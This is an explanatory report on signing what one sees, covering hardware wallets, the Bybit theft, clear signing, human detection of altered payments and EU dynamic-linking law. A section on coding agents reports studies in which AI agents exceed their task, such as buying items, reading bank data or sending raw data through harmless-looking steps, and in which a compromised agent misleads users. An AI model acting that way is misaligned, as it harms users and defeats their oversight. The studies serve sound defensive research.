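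### Simpler formats

If a flexible format causes the problem, signers can use a less flexible one. A program can refuse to sign files with scripts, macros or content fetched from elsewhere, or it can accept only formats that have no such features. Contracts that depend on a spreadsheet's formulas, for instance, then become unusable. A secure viewer would keep more formats available, but it would have to interpret all of them correctly, which brings back the complexity.

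Josang and Alfayyadh (2008), in *Robust WYSIWYS*, show how far the restriction may have to go. Their method protects the integrity of a document and its signature, but it applies directly only to text in ASCII, the basic set of unaccented letters, digits and punctuation. Documents with more elaborate formatting would first need a specially defined layout language. ASCII is enough for a payment order of €123.50, if the order writes EUR for the euro sign, but not for a contract with tables and drawings.

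Plain text still depends on the program that displays it. The signer's and verifier's programs must use the same character table, and neither may cut off long lines. Relying on them for this requires less trust than relying on a PDF viewer.

Restricting the format does not secure the computer itself. Josang and Alfayyadh argue that people can hardly ever establish the integrity of a general-purpose computer, so signing on one is in principle untrustworthy. They point out that this harms both sides, because a malfunction can make someone liable for a document she never approved or free her from one she did approve.

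### Displays that malware cannot reach

No document format would have stopped the malicious browser extension that Gühring described, because the customer's screen showed one order while the bank received another.

A trusted display is a screen that malware on the customer's main computer cannot alter. It might be part of a dedicated card reader or a small device that holds the signing key. The computer sends the order to the device, which shows the amount and payee, waits for a button press and then signs. If malware changes the order to pay €2,000 to another account, the device shows that amount and account.

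The device must compute the signature from the same data that it displays. If the computer sends one line of text to show and a separate hash to sign, malware can send "€123.50 to Merchant A" with the hash of some other order, and the separate screen gives no protection. The owner must also keep the key in the device. *What You See is What Gets Signed*, an earlier design for signing contracts on untrusted computers, combines the two requirements that people sign only the document they can see and that nobody can trick them into giving their keys away.

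A customer who relies on a trusted display must trust the maker of the device and everyone who handles it before the customer does, including sellers like those who offered altered card readers on eBay. A more common limit is the size of the screen, which has room for an amount and an account number, but few people would read a forty-page contract on it. The device must also be able to interpret the data it receives. Adding support for PDF files would introduce that format's ambiguities and a large amount of new code.

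### Signing a hash with Estonia's ID card

Estonia's ID card contains a signing key that its owner unlocks with a PIN. *WYSIWYS Extensions to the Estonian ID Card Browser Signing Architecture* (Veromann, 2021) reports that Estonians made more than 600 million digital signatures between 2002 and 2021. Many people used the card on websites to confirm bank payments or sign petitions to parliament.

When a customer used the system on her bank's website, the site prepared the document, computed its hash and sent the hash to a program on her computer. The program opened a window that asked for her PIN but did not show the document. Her card then signed the hash. The site might have displayed the payment on its own page, but she had no way to check that the hash belonged to that payment. Even if she had seen the hash, she would have needed the document and a second computer to check it.

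The customer therefore had to trust the website completely. Veromann describes three ways this could go wrong. A dishonest site could send the hash of a loan contract. Attackers could take over an honest site. In late 2020, attackers broke into servers at several Estonian ministries, although nobody has linked that attack to forged documents. A fake shop could also pass on a signing request from a real service. In a 2020 study by the bank SEB, only about one person in ten could clearly recognize a fake website. A victim might not find out for a long time, because banks often did not let customers download the document they had signed.

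Veromann built two modified versions of the software and in April 2021 showed them to the Estonian authority responsible for it. In the first, the site sends plain text instead of a hash. The PIN window shows about 500 characters of the text at a time, and the customer can scroll through a little over 8,000. Her own computer then builds the signature data and computes the hash. This suits payments, but she can sign only one plain-text file at a time.

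The site also takes on a new risk because it no longer prepares the signature data itself. Veromann warns that the site must check what it receives for unwanted additions. Otherwise, a customer could return a valid signature with a note that she does not agree to what she signed.

In the second version, the site sends the whole package of files, which opens in DigiDoc4, the desktop program Estonians already use for signing. The title bar names the website that made the request. The customer can open each file, sign, keep a copy and send the package back. The same method would work for Estonia's phone-based signatures, which also didn't let customers see what they were signing. The method handles any type of file, but DigiDoc4 does not open the files automatically, so a customer in a hurry can sign without looking. Latvia's signing program does show the document automatically, but Veromann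 notes that it may display proprietary formats, such as Word's, incorrectly.

Both versions remove the need to trust the website, but the customer must still trust her computer, where malware could change the text in the PIN window or replace the files before DigiDoc4 hashes them. With the DigiDoc4 version, she must also trust whichever program opens the file. If that program is a vulnerable PDF viewer, a shadow attack still works.

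### Blind signing in cryptocurrency wallets

Cryptocurrency has made these old problems expensive. Ethereum is a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain. Programs on it called smart contracts hold and move money. An account's owner approves each transaction by signing it, and no bank can reverse a mistake. Careful owners keep the signing key in a hardware wallet, a small device with its own trusted display.

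The trouble lies in what the wallet can put on that display. Suppose a customer pays Merchant A 123.50 in a digital currency tied to the dollar. Her transaction asks the currency's smart contract to run a function named `transfer`, and the request consists of three parts:

- four bytes, `a9059cbb`, which come from a hash of the function's name and the types of its inputs
- Merchant A's address, a long number
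- the amount, as a whole number that ends in `75c75e0` in hexadecimal

If the currency has six decimal places, that last number, 123,500,000, means 123.50. With 18 decimal places, it would mean about a tenth of a billionth of a unit. The request includes neither the number of decimal places nor the currency's name, so many wallets have shown the raw data or a hash and asked the owner to confirm, which is called blind signing.

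EIP-712, an Ethereum standard for structured messages, improves on this. An application sends the wallet named fields, each with a type such as an address or a whole number, and the wallet can display them before it hashes and signs them. However, the types do not explain what the values mean. Castillo, Rein and colleagues (2024), in *ERC-7730*, point out that a whole number could be a date, a percentage or an amount, and that developers name functions for other developers. EIP-712 also fails when a field contains a complete request to another contract, because the wallet displays that request as hexadecimal digits.

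### The Bybit theft

Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange, kept a large reserve in a smart contract from the company Safe. At least three of Bybit's authorized signers had to approve every transaction, which they did through Safe's website and their hardware wallets. On 21 February 2025, attackers emptied the reserve. *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) reports that they took more than $1.4 billion, including 401,347 ether, Ethereum's own currency. CertiK's *Bybit Incident Technical Analysis* puts the loss at about $1.46 billion. It was the largest cryptocurrency theft recorded until then, and the FBI attributed it to North Korea's Lazarus Group, according to *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* in Communications of the ACM.

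The attackers did not break any signature. Rivas and colleagues reconstructed the attack from the altered code on Safe's website:

1. The attackers compromised a Safe developer's computer and used it to change a script on the website. The site went on working normally for everybody except Bybit's signers.
2. When a signer approved what looked like a routine transfer, the script saved a copy of the details and sent a different order to the signer's wallet.
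3. After the wallet had signed, the script put the original details back and attached the new signature to them. The next signer probably saw the routine transfer on the website as well.
4. The attackers collected the signatures and submitted the real order themselves.

Gühring's browser extension had used much the same trick. At Bybit, one altered script could deceive all three people who had to agree, because they relied on the same website for a readable description of the transaction. Requiring three people was supposed to make the arrangement safer.

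The order was disguised as a call to a function named `transfer`, with an address and an amount of zero, in a contract the attackers had written. The function overwrote the place where Bybit's contract stored the address of its controlling program, and transferred nothing. This worked because the script had also changed a field called `operation` from 0 to 1, which lets another contract's code alter the data of the contract that calls it. From then on, the attackers' program controlled the reserve.

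It is less certain what the hardware wallets displayed. According to CertiK, Bybit's chief executive said that Safe's website displayed a legitimate transaction while the malicious data went to the signers' Ledger devices. Communications of the ACM reports that the signers approved the transaction without verifying the full details on the devices. The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine* reports that Changpeng Zhao, former head of the exchange Binance, publicly asked whether this had been blind signing or a failure to check properly.

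Both may be true. Rivas and colleagues reproduced the two orders on a wallet that supports EIP-712, a Trezor Model T. The orders differed in the `operation` field and the long string of data, so a signer who knew what to look for could have caught the fraud. A wallet without that support would have shown only a hash. Even the changed `operation` field might not have alarmed an expert, because Bybit had made a genuine transfer of the same type on 14 January. Malware could not alter the devices' screens, but they did not show in any understandable form that the order would hand over control of the reserve.

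Safe's server also accepted a signature that did not match the order stored beside it. Safe has since added a check for this, which would have interrupted this version of the attack. Attackers who control a website's script can still change what the page displays in other ways.

Rivas and colleagues suggest that Bybit should have used a simpler contract that could only send ether and tokens. Its messages would have been readable under EIP-712, and it would have had no function for running other people's code. This applies the restricted format to transactions instead of documents. They also suggest an internal service that compares each transaction with the exchange's own rules. Such a service can check hexadecimal without fatigue, but somebody has to protect it and its rules.

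### Describing transactions in plain words

Most owners cannot write their own smart contract, so wallet makers have looked for a way to explain existing contracts. They call this clear signing. Its main standard is ERC-7730, which the wallet maker Ledger started and Castillo and colleagues now write.

The standard defines a descriptor, a file that explains how to display requests to a particular contract. For the payment to Merchant A, the wallet would use it like this:

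1. The wallet checks that the descriptor lists the contract's address on this blockchain. If it does not, the wallet must not use it.
2. It finds the entry for `transfer(address to,uint256 value)`, hashes the name and types, and confirms that the result begins with the four bytes in the request.
3. It reads the sentence in that entry, "Send {value} to {to}".
4. It looks up the currency's symbol and number of decimal places, turns 123500000 into 123.50, and replaces the address with a name if it has a trusted source for one.

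The owner then reads something like "Send 123.50 USDT to Merchant A", but the signed data do not change. Ethereum's guide *Add clear signing to your protocol with ERC-7730* explains that the descriptor is separate from the contract, so developers can write one for an old contract without replacing the contract.

Ledger introduced clear signing in 2023. On 12 May 2026, a working group of wallet developers, security firms and the Ethereum Foundation launched it as a shared standard, and the foundation took over as steward of the registry that stores the descriptors. The announcement, *Clear Signing* (Bruikman, 2026), lists MetaMask, Trezor, WalletConnect and Fireblocks among the contributors, but adoption is still uneven. The specification is still a draft. It lists version 1 as deprecated and version 2.1.0 as active, but according to Ledger's *ERC-7730 quick reference*, the company's tools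 and the registry still use version 1.

The number of contracts is a bigger obstacle. Sourcify, which matches smart contracts to their published source code, holds more than 28 million. Many of these don't need a descriptor because they are copies or no longer in use. In the discussion thread *EIP-7730*, Alex Forshtat, who co-wrote the standard, still expects people to keep falling back on blind signing for many years.

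This fallback matters for attacks like the one on Bybit. The signers' order contained another order, so a wallet would have needed to show both in readable form. Castillo and colleagues expect displays of nested requests to work only with restrictions at first, especially on hardware wallets. The attackers' contract would presumably have had no trustworthy descriptor. A wallet that refused to sign anything it could not show in readable form would have stopped the theft, but it would also have blocked many honest transactions. A warning would have left the decision to the signers, who were used to approving data they could not read.

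### Who vouches for the description

Clear signing adds a new target for forgery, the descriptor. If an attacker can get a false descriptor into the wallet, the trusted display will show "Claim your reward" for a transaction that gives away the owner's savings, and the signature will be valid even though the device worked correctly.

Castillo and colleagues describe several ways to mislead an owner even when the descriptor is correctly formatted. A worthless token can report its symbol as USDT, so that a payment in it looks like dollars. A compromised naming service can attach a familiar name to the attacker's address. An attacker can also put words into a value that the wallet inserts in its sentence. If he names a token "USDT to Merchant A", the owner may read "Send 100 USDT to Merchant A to 0x123…" and stop before the real address. Castillo and colleagues want wallets to warn about unknown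 tokens and recommend showing full addresses beside names. Both measures make the display longer and harder to read, a problem clear signing was meant to avoid.

Anyone can submit a descriptor to the registry, so being listed there doesn't guarantee that it is correct. There is also no way to tell who has reviewed it. Under a related proposal, *ERC-8176*, wallet makers, auditors and other reviewers would sign statements that a descriptor is correct, and each wallet would decide whose statements to accept. Another proposal, *ERC-8283*, would put the registry itself on the blockchain, where anyone could add entries and wallets could look up both the entries and the reviewers' statements.

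In practice, the owner trusts the wallet maker for both the device and the choice of reviewers. This is still an improvement on Bybit's position, because the description no longer has to come from the website that requests the signature. An attacker who takes over the website must also deceive or compromise a reviewer. But a mistake by a popular reviewer could affect users of many wallets at once.

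One participant in the *EIP-7730* thread considers this a fatal weakness. He calls central registries and signed descriptions "honeypots for attackers" and predicts that wallet makers will support only the ten or so most popular applications, because checking more would be too much work. He prefers designs that let the wallet obtain a description without relying on a central party. His objection is strongest for registries where a single party decides what to include. Under the current plan, several reviewers can vouch for the same file and anyone can copy the registry, but this helps only if wallets require approval from more than one reviewer.

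Reviewers also need a way to withdraw their approval. Bartosz Rozwarski, who also co-wrote the standard, argues in the same thread that a wallet can refuse to display a description once its approval is withdrawn. Forshtat replies that this is too weak while blind signing remains common. If attackers take over a contract and reviewers withdraw its descriptor, the owner sees the same unreadable data as for thousands of harmless contracts, and may sign. He wants a separate status for contracts that reviewers have removed as malicious, so that the wallet can show this to the owner.

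A correct descriptor can also go out of date. Many contracts keep a permanent address but let their operators replace the program behind it. Castillo and colleagues advise tying the descriptor to the permanent address and updating it when the functions change. If a new program keeps the old function names but does something different, the wallet will find a match and display the old description. The reviewer's signature does not bind the program to do what the descriptor says it is supposed to do.

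The Ethereum Foundation began exploring a partial answer, called native transaction assertions, in October 2026. The signer would approve a condition on the final result, and the blockchain would enforce it. For example, an owner might require that a transaction take no more than 123.50 from her account. If the contract tried to take more, the whole transaction would fail. She would depend less on the description of the contract's code, but would still have to read the condition on a screen and tell whether it was the one she wanted.

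## Whether people notice altered transaction details

A trusted display can show a customer that her €123.50 is about to go to the wrong account, but this helps only if she compares the account number on the screen with the one she meant to pay. In experiments, many people don't make this comparison, and how many do depends a good deal on what the prompt shows and how often it appears.

### Account numbers in text messages

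AlZomai, Alfayyadh and colleagues (2008), in *An Experimental Investigation of the Usability of Transaction Authorization*, examined the text-message method that Gühring described. They built a simulated online bank and asked participants to make several transfers as its customers. Each participant received a text message with the destination account and a code, and had to copy the code into the website to confirm the transfer. In some messages the account number was wrong, as it would be if malware had changed the order. The attack succeeded if the participant entered the code anyway.

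According to the university's 2007 press release, *Human error puts online banking security at risk*, 21% of attacks succeeded when the researchers altered five or more digits, and 61% succeeded when they altered only one. A follow-up paper, *Display Security for Online Transactions* (Alzomai, Alfayyadh and Jøsang), gives the same rates but describes the larger change as half of the account number's eight digits.

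The design of the task probably explains much of this. The customer has to copy the code to complete the transfer, but she doesn't have to read the account number. The follow-up paper also warns that checking every transfer becomes tedious and that international account numbers, which can have up to 30 characters, make it harder.

Suppose malware redirects 1,000 payments of €2,000 each, and customers behave as they did in the experiment:

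- If many digits differ, customers notice 79% of the changes. They stop 790 payments and approve 210, and the attackers take €420,000.
- If one digit differs, customers notice 39%. They stop 390 payments and approve 610, and the attackers take €1,220,000.

The 21% figure is more realistic for bank transfers because the one-digit version would be hard for an attacker to carry out. Only 72 numbers differ from a given eight-digit account number in a single digit. An attacker with 1,000 accounts scattered among the 100 million possible numbers has about a 1 in 1,400 chance of owning one of those 72.

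Losses could also be lower than €420,000, because a customer who notices the change can report the attacker's account. If the attacker sends the payments one at a time and the bank freezes his account at the first report, an average of only 0.27 payments go through before that. He can avoid this by sending all 1,000 payments at once.

### How much differs and how much is visible

Cryptocurrency attackers can choose a similar-looking address much more easily, because anyone can generate new addresses for free. *EthClipper* (2021) describes malware that waits for the user to copy an address, then replaces it with the most similar-looking one from a large collection of prepared addresses. The hardware wallet then correctly displays the attacker's address, which looks roughly like the one the user expected.

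*EthClipper* cites an experiment by Almutairi and Al-Megren, who substituted characters in Bitcoin addresses while ten participants compared and confirmed them on a KeepKey hardware wallet. Most participants caught only some of the substitutions, and they wrongly approved more addresses when more characters matched. Ten people are too few to estimate a reliable rate, but the pattern agrees with the text-message experiment.

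Many wallets help attackers by shortening addresses. MetaMask, one of the most popular, replaced 80% of the characters with an ellipsis when *EthClipper* appeared. An Ethereum address has 40 hexadecimal digits, so about eight stayed visible. Matching eight digits takes an average of about 16⁸, or 4.3 billion, attempts. An attacker generating ten million addresses a second would need about seven minutes. Matching all 40 digits would take about 10⁴⁸ attempts.

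In address poisoning, criminals use such lookalikes without infecting anyone's computer. *There Will Be Spam* (2026) describes how an attacker watches the blockchain for a payment, generates an address that begins and ends like the payee's, and sends the payer a transfer of zero or a tiny amount. The lookalike then appears in the payer's transaction history, and she may copy it the next time she pays the same person.

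*Blockchain Address Poisoning* counted 6,633 incidents with total losses of at least $83.8 million, or about $12,600 each. Many victims missed the difference between the lookalike address and the intended one even though real money was at stake. The count does not give a detection rate, because nobody knows how many people saw a lookalike address and avoided it.

Showing the full address lets people find a difference, but they still have to look for it. Software can compare all 40 digits and warn about an address that nearly matches an earlier payee's. *Ethereum Crypto Wallets under Address Poisoning* (2025) found only three wallets that gave an explicit warning before a transfer to a phishing address.

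### Watching, retyping and automatic comparison

People noticed a higher share of changes when the text changed as they watched. In a preliminary study reported in *IntegriScreen* (2020), participants filled in bank transfers, each with a payee's name, an amount, a reference and an account number of 16 to 24 characters. Simulated malware changed a field while the participant was typing, or after three seconds without activity. Participants noticed 51 of 56 changes (91.1%) without any training in what to look for. Text that changes by itself probably attracts more attention than a wrong number in a finished message. Malware can avoid this kind of detection by altering the order as it leaves the computer, without changing what the screen shows.

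A bank can also ask the customer to type part of the payee's account number into the device that computes her code, as the British card readers did. If she takes the digits from Merchant A's invoice, her code will not match a redirected order, and the bank will refuse the payment even if she notices nothing. If she takes them from a web page that malware has altered, she will approve a payment to the attacker. The instructions therefore have to tell her where to find the digits. This argument is based on how the codes work, not on an experiment. If she types only four digits, an attacker can still use an account whose number has the same ending, a weakness that Drimer and colleagues exploited.

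In their follow-up paper, Alzomai and colleagues proposed having the phone make the comparison. The customer photographs the order on her computer screen, and the phone reads the text and compares it with the bank's message. Twelve people tried this 60 times with an iPhone 3GS, and the phone read the details correctly 49 times, though current phones would do better.

### Explaining an unfamiliar request

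Smart contract users often have no number to compare and must instead understand what a request will do. In *What I Sign Is Not What I See*, Qin and Duan (2026) gave 128 people who had used cryptocurrency wallets six requests each in a simulated wallet. Half saw an imitation of MetaMask's ordinary screen, and the rest saw the same screen with a plain-language summary and a colour-coded risk rating added.

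Two of the requests were dangerous. With the ordinary screen, 36.5% of participants approved unlimited spending from their account and 32.7% approved a phishing request. With the explanation, these rates fell to 9.8% and 17.7%. Approval of a harmless login rose from 61.5% to 86.3%, so the explanation did more than make people suspicious. One drawback was that approval of a currency swap, which the researchers rated as medium risk, fell from 73.1% to 51.0%.

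The paper reports 64 people in each group, but some of its tests use 103 people in total, and the published percentages fit groups of 52 and 51. Participants also saw a correct risk rating, so some may simply have followed a red label. One participant said that a wrong explanation would be worse than none.

### What an approval rate can show

AI agents have brought the same problem to people who never use a wallet. A coding agent, for example, may ask dozens of times a day whether it can run a command. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* uses the term "approval fatigue" for when such prompts lead people to stop paying close attention to what they approve. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) cites an earlier Anthropic figure that users of Claude Code, one of the most widely used coding agents, approved 93% of its permission prompts. In August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default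 in Claude Code* (2026) put the rate at 97%.

A 97% approval rate does not prove that people click without reading, because a careful user can have an even higher rate. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 10 are harmful. A perfectly careful user refuses only those 10 and approves 99%. A user who reads nothing and refuses 3% at random approves 97%, but stops an average of only 0.3 harmful requests.

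*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes an automatic reviewer at OpenAI that approved 99.1% of a sample of requests from the company's own coding agents. Users had already approved these requests, so a high rate was to be expected. The reviewer also refused 90.3% of artificial cases in which an agent did something harmful that went beyond its task, so a high approval rate doesn't necessarily mean that a reviewer is bad at refusing.

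Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, compared with 3% of its permission requests. This may be because people read plans more carefully or because plans contain more to disagree with.

A better test is to plant a request that the user should refuse. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue is the obvious explanation for the decline, but people who click quickly may also be more likely to reach 50 prompts. The testers had no code of their own at risk, and Anthropic was using the result to promote an automatic check that blocked 89% of the same commands. Even so, the low refusal rate suggests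 that most testers did not read the prompt carefully.

Developers describe much the same habit. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 users of coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices approved actions this way more often than those who did not. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) found that practitioners gave up reading because of time pressure, fatigue or too much information, and warned against treating repeated approval as a sign of growing trust.

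Sometimes reading the prompt would not have helped. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review played a part in 105. Users had switched on automatic approval in 80 of these, and the prompt was uninformative in 31, with some reports counted under both. A request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but the script can contain anything. A user who sees only that command can't tell what it will do, just as the owner of a wallet that shows only a hash can't tell what the transaction will do.

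### Fewer prompts or better ones

An agent can also do something forbidden through steps that each look harmless. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) describe a user who tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file, then asks to send `report.csv` to the auditor. Nothing in the approval prompt looks wrong, because the recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary.

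Eighty volunteers, divided among four kinds of prompt, each judged 12 requests, half of them harmful. The most detailed prompt quoted the user's original instruction and stated the combined effect of the agent's steps, for example that the attachment came from raw invoice rows.

| Prompt | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
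| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Details, original instruction and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| Same facts with a statement of the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Adding the consequence statement to the log may have helped further, but the adjusted difference of 7.9 percentage points has a 95% interval from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. Participants also found both detailed prompts much more demanding than the short one.

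At these speeds, 100 short prompts take 27 minutes and 30 consequence statements take 17. The short prompt stopped 45% of harmful requests and the consequence statement stopped 75.8%, so the 30 statements would stop more harm if they covered more than about 59% (45 / 75.8) of the harmful actions. Participants saw only 12 short prompts each, and the threshold would be lower if users tired of them over 100. But someone has to write the consequence statements, and in a separate test the researchers' own software detected 89.2% of violations.

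Cutting the number of prompts does not help by itself. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond its task, such as reading bank transactions or buying a lounge pass. One group decided on every action and blocked 59.6% of those seven actions. Another group first set rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18, but blocked only about 40% of the seven.

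Little of the harm came from the rules themselves. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved 133 of the 199 unrequested actions they were asked about. Some of these approvals may not have been mistakes. Everyone in this group who saw the request to call the airport and confirm the flight approved it, and a real traveller might well want that call. Yan also added people to the rules group after random assignment had ended, which somewhat weakens the comparison.

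In *When Should Users Check?* (2025), seven of eight participants were dissatisfied with agents that asked for confirmation only at the end, because an early mistake could mean redoing the whole task. For a payment, redoing may be impossible. It is probably better for an agent to carry out routine steps without asking, then show the full details and ask for approval before an action that is hard to reverse, such as a first payment to a new account. Asking for approval of every action provides little protection once the user stops reading the requests, even though it covers more actions.

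### Simulated money and suspicious participants

None of the experiments above put the participants' own money at risk. People playing a bank customer lose nothing if they approve a transfer to the wrong account, so they may check less than they would at home. This would make the measured detection rates too low.

Other features raise the rates. Participants who know that a study is about security look for something wrong, and half the requests in Hossain and colleagues' study were harmful, while a real customer might make thousands of payments without encountering an altered one. *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) gave 303 people ordinary work tasks without mentioning security, and only 8.6% perceived that a compromised agent was misleading them. Nobody has shown that the upward and downward errors cancel out, so a bank should not treat 79% as the share of real attacks its customers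 would stop.

Comparisons within one experiment are more reliable because both groups have the same artificial money and suspicions. The finding that people miss one changed digit more often than several probably holds outside the laboratory, and losses from lookalike addresses support it. These rates do not apply to scams in which the victim knowingly pays the fraudster.

A bank could better measure how often people notice altered transaction details by testing its own customers, with their consent, and cancelling any altered payment they approve. The tests would have to be rare, or customers would learn to assume that a wrong account number was probably another test.

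## Dynamic linking in European payment law

Article 97(2) of the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2015/2366* (2015), known as PSD2, requires banks, card issuers and payment companies to show a customer the amount and payee of an online payment and to tie her approval to both. They don't have to check whether she read these details.

PSD2's dynamic linking rule applies to strong customer authentication, a check that uses at least two of three kinds of evidence: something the customer knows (such as a PIN), has (such as a phone) or is (such as a fingerprint). A bank must carry out this check when the customer logs in to an account online, makes an electronic payment or does anything else remotely that could lead to fraud. If the payment is remote, which usually means over the internet, the check must also "dynamically link the transaction to a specific amount and a specific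 payee" (PSD2, quoted by the testing company UL, 2019). Logging in requires strong authentication but not the link, because it involves no amount or payee.

### What Article 5 requires

Article 5(1)(a) of Commission Delegated Regulation 2018/389, under the heading *Dynamic linking*, requires the bank to make the payer aware of the amount and the payee. In the running example, a text message that gives €123.50 and Merchant A's account would meet this requirement, but a code alone would not. A customer can be "aware" in this sense without checking these details, as many participants in AlZomai and colleagues' text-message experiment were.

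Under Article 5(1)(b), the authentication code must be specific to the amount and payee that the customer agreed to when she started the payment. A code that her device computes from the amount 12,350 cents and the account number 30417265 meets this condition. NatWest's old card-reader codes would not have met it because they left out the amount.

Under Article 5(1)(c), the code the bank accepts must correspond to the original amount and to the identity of the payee the customer agreed to. A bank breaks this rule if it verifies the customer's order but pays a different one from the same message, as in the XML attacks, even though the code it checked was genuine.

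Under Article 5(1)(d), any change to the amount or the payee must invalidate the code. If Merchant A adds €4.90 for delivery after the customer approves €123.50, the bank cannot use her code for the new total of €128.40.

Article 5(2) also requires the bank to protect the confidentiality, authenticity and integrity of the amount, the payee and whatever it displays to the customer, from the generation of the code to its use. This covers malware that shows the customer false details without changing the order. A bank can choose between card readers, text messages and apps, because the article does not prescribe a trusted display or any other technology.

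These conditions add to Article 4 of the same regulation, which lets a bank accept each code only once. The two articles address alteration and replay, but only for the amount and the payee. If malware changes the delivery address on Merchant A's website, or replaces a lamp with gift cards at the same price, the customer's code is still valid.

### Partial account numbers, batches and unknown amounts

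A questioner told the European Banking Authority (EBA), the EU agency that drafted these standards, that some code-generating devices accept only digits, while an IBAN, the international form of a bank account number, also contains letters. In its published answer, *Definition of payee for dynamic linking*, the EBA replied that the code may include a meaningful part of the IBAN, "or none at all", provided the bank meets all the conditions of Article 5(1).

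Although the code has to be specific to the payee, "none at all" makes sense for the random codes that banks send by text message, because the bank's own record ties each code to its payment order.

If a code covers only the last four digits of the account number, as NatWest's did, the bank fails condition (d) unless it has another way to detect a switch to an account with the same ending. Leaving out the two letters of a German IBAN is much safer, because 20 digits remain.

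A company may approve a batch of payments, such as its payroll, with one code. Article 5(3)(b) requires that code to be specific to the total amount and the payees. In *Dynamic linking for batch transactions*, the EBA explains that the bank must link the code to every payee and that the payer should be able to check the list but doesn't have to. Mennes' suggestion of showing the payer only the riskiest payments therefore works only if she can also open the rest.

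Article 5(3)(b) leaves a gap because it lists the total and the payees but not the individual amounts. Suppose a company approves €2,000 for Anna and €3,000 for Boris, and malware changes this to €500 for Anna and €4,500 for Boris. The total is still €5,000 and the payees are the same, so a code that covers only these is still valid. A hash of all the payments, which Mennes recommends, would reveal the change and is therefore stricter than the article requires.

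A hotel often asks a card issuer to block money before it knows the final bill. Article 5(3)(a) ties the authentication code to the exact amount the customer agreed to have blocked. If she lets the hotel block €150 and the bill comes to €131.20, her code covers the €150, which makes it an approval up to a limit.

An industry group working on mobile payments asked the EBA about cases where a customer uses her fingerprint on her phone before another company has supplied the amount and payee. The EBA replied, in *Clarification on where the creation of the authentication code with dynamic linking*, that the bank can generate the code and link it to the amount and payee at any stage before she finally authorises the payment, and need not do so on her phone.

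All the conditions of Article 5 still apply in that case. A fingerprint the customer gave while the screen showed no price is therefore not enough by itself. Before the payment becomes final, the bank has to make her aware that she is paying €123.50 to Merchant A, and the code it accepts has to match the amount and payee she agreed to.

### Payments without strong authentication

Dynamic linking is part of strong authentication, so a payment exempt from strong authentication is also exempt from dynamic linking. The *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* (2025), by the EBA and the European Central Bank (ECB), summarizes the exemptions, which are in Articles 11 to 18 of the delegated regulation. Banks can choose whether to use an exemption, but a bank that uses one is liable for any unauthorised payment that results.

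| Exemption | Condition | €123.50 to Merchant A |
|---|---|---|
| Low value | Small payments, up to a limit on their number or total | Too large |
| Unattended terminals | Tolls, parking and transport fares | Does not apply |
| Trusted beneficiary | The customer used strong authentication to put the payee on a list | Exempt if Merchant A is on her list |
| Recurring payment | She approved the series with strong authentication | Exempt after the first payment |
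| Own accounts | She holds both accounts at the same bank | Does not apply |
| Corporate systems | A business pays through a secure protocol | Does not apply |
| Low risk | The bank has low fraud rates and judges a remote payment of up to €500 to be safe | Possible |

These exemptions reduce protection by different amounts. If Merchant A is on the customer's trusted list, a thief who controls her session can pay Merchant A without a code, but he needs strong authentication to add his own account to the list. Even so, the EBA and ECB found a higher fraud rate for payments to trusted beneficiaries than for credit transfers as a whole. One possible reason is that fraudsters talk victims into adding them to the list. Under the low-risk exemption, the customer doesn't use a code to approve the amount or the payee, and the bank relies on its own analysis of the payment.

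Some payments fall outside the requirement. The law requires strong authentication when a customer gives a merchant a mandate to charge her card, but not for later charges the merchant makes under it without any action by her. Orders by post or telephone also fall outside the requirement.

In 2024, such merchant-initiated payments made up 22% of the remote card payments without strong authentication, and the low-risk exemption accounted for another 29%. Banks reported a further 26% as outside the rules for other reasons. The EBA and ECB considered this share high and wanted to investigate whether banks had applied the rules correctly.

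In 2024, banks used strong authentication for 77% of all electronic credit transfers and 64% of all card payments by value. By number, they used it for only 40% of card payments, mostly because people tap their cards in shops. Those payments are not remote, so they would not have needed dynamic linking.

### Fraud with and without strong authentication

The EBA and ECB's report covers the European Economic Area (EEA), which consists of the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. Fraud there came to €4.2 billion in 2024, 17% more than in 2023 but only about 0.002% of the value of all payments. The table's amounts for e-money and cash withdrawals are the number of fraudulent payments multiplied by their average value.

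| Payment type | Fraud in 2024 | Share of payment value | Average fraudulent payment | Effect of strong authentication on the fraud rate within the EEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit transfers | €2.5 billion | 0.001% | €2,155 | Rate is higher with it |
| Cards | €1.3 billion | 0.033% | €76 | Rate is about twice as high without it |
| E-money | €102 million | 0.018% | €105 | Rate is higher without it |
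| Cash withdrawals | €135 million | 0.010% | €363 | No comparison |
| Direct debits | €112 million | 0.001% | €1,516 | No comparison |

The last column compares groups of payments, and the differences between them are not necessarily caused by the authentication. For example, banks tend to exempt the safest credit transfers, such as those between a customer's own accounts, and use strong authentication for the riskier ones.

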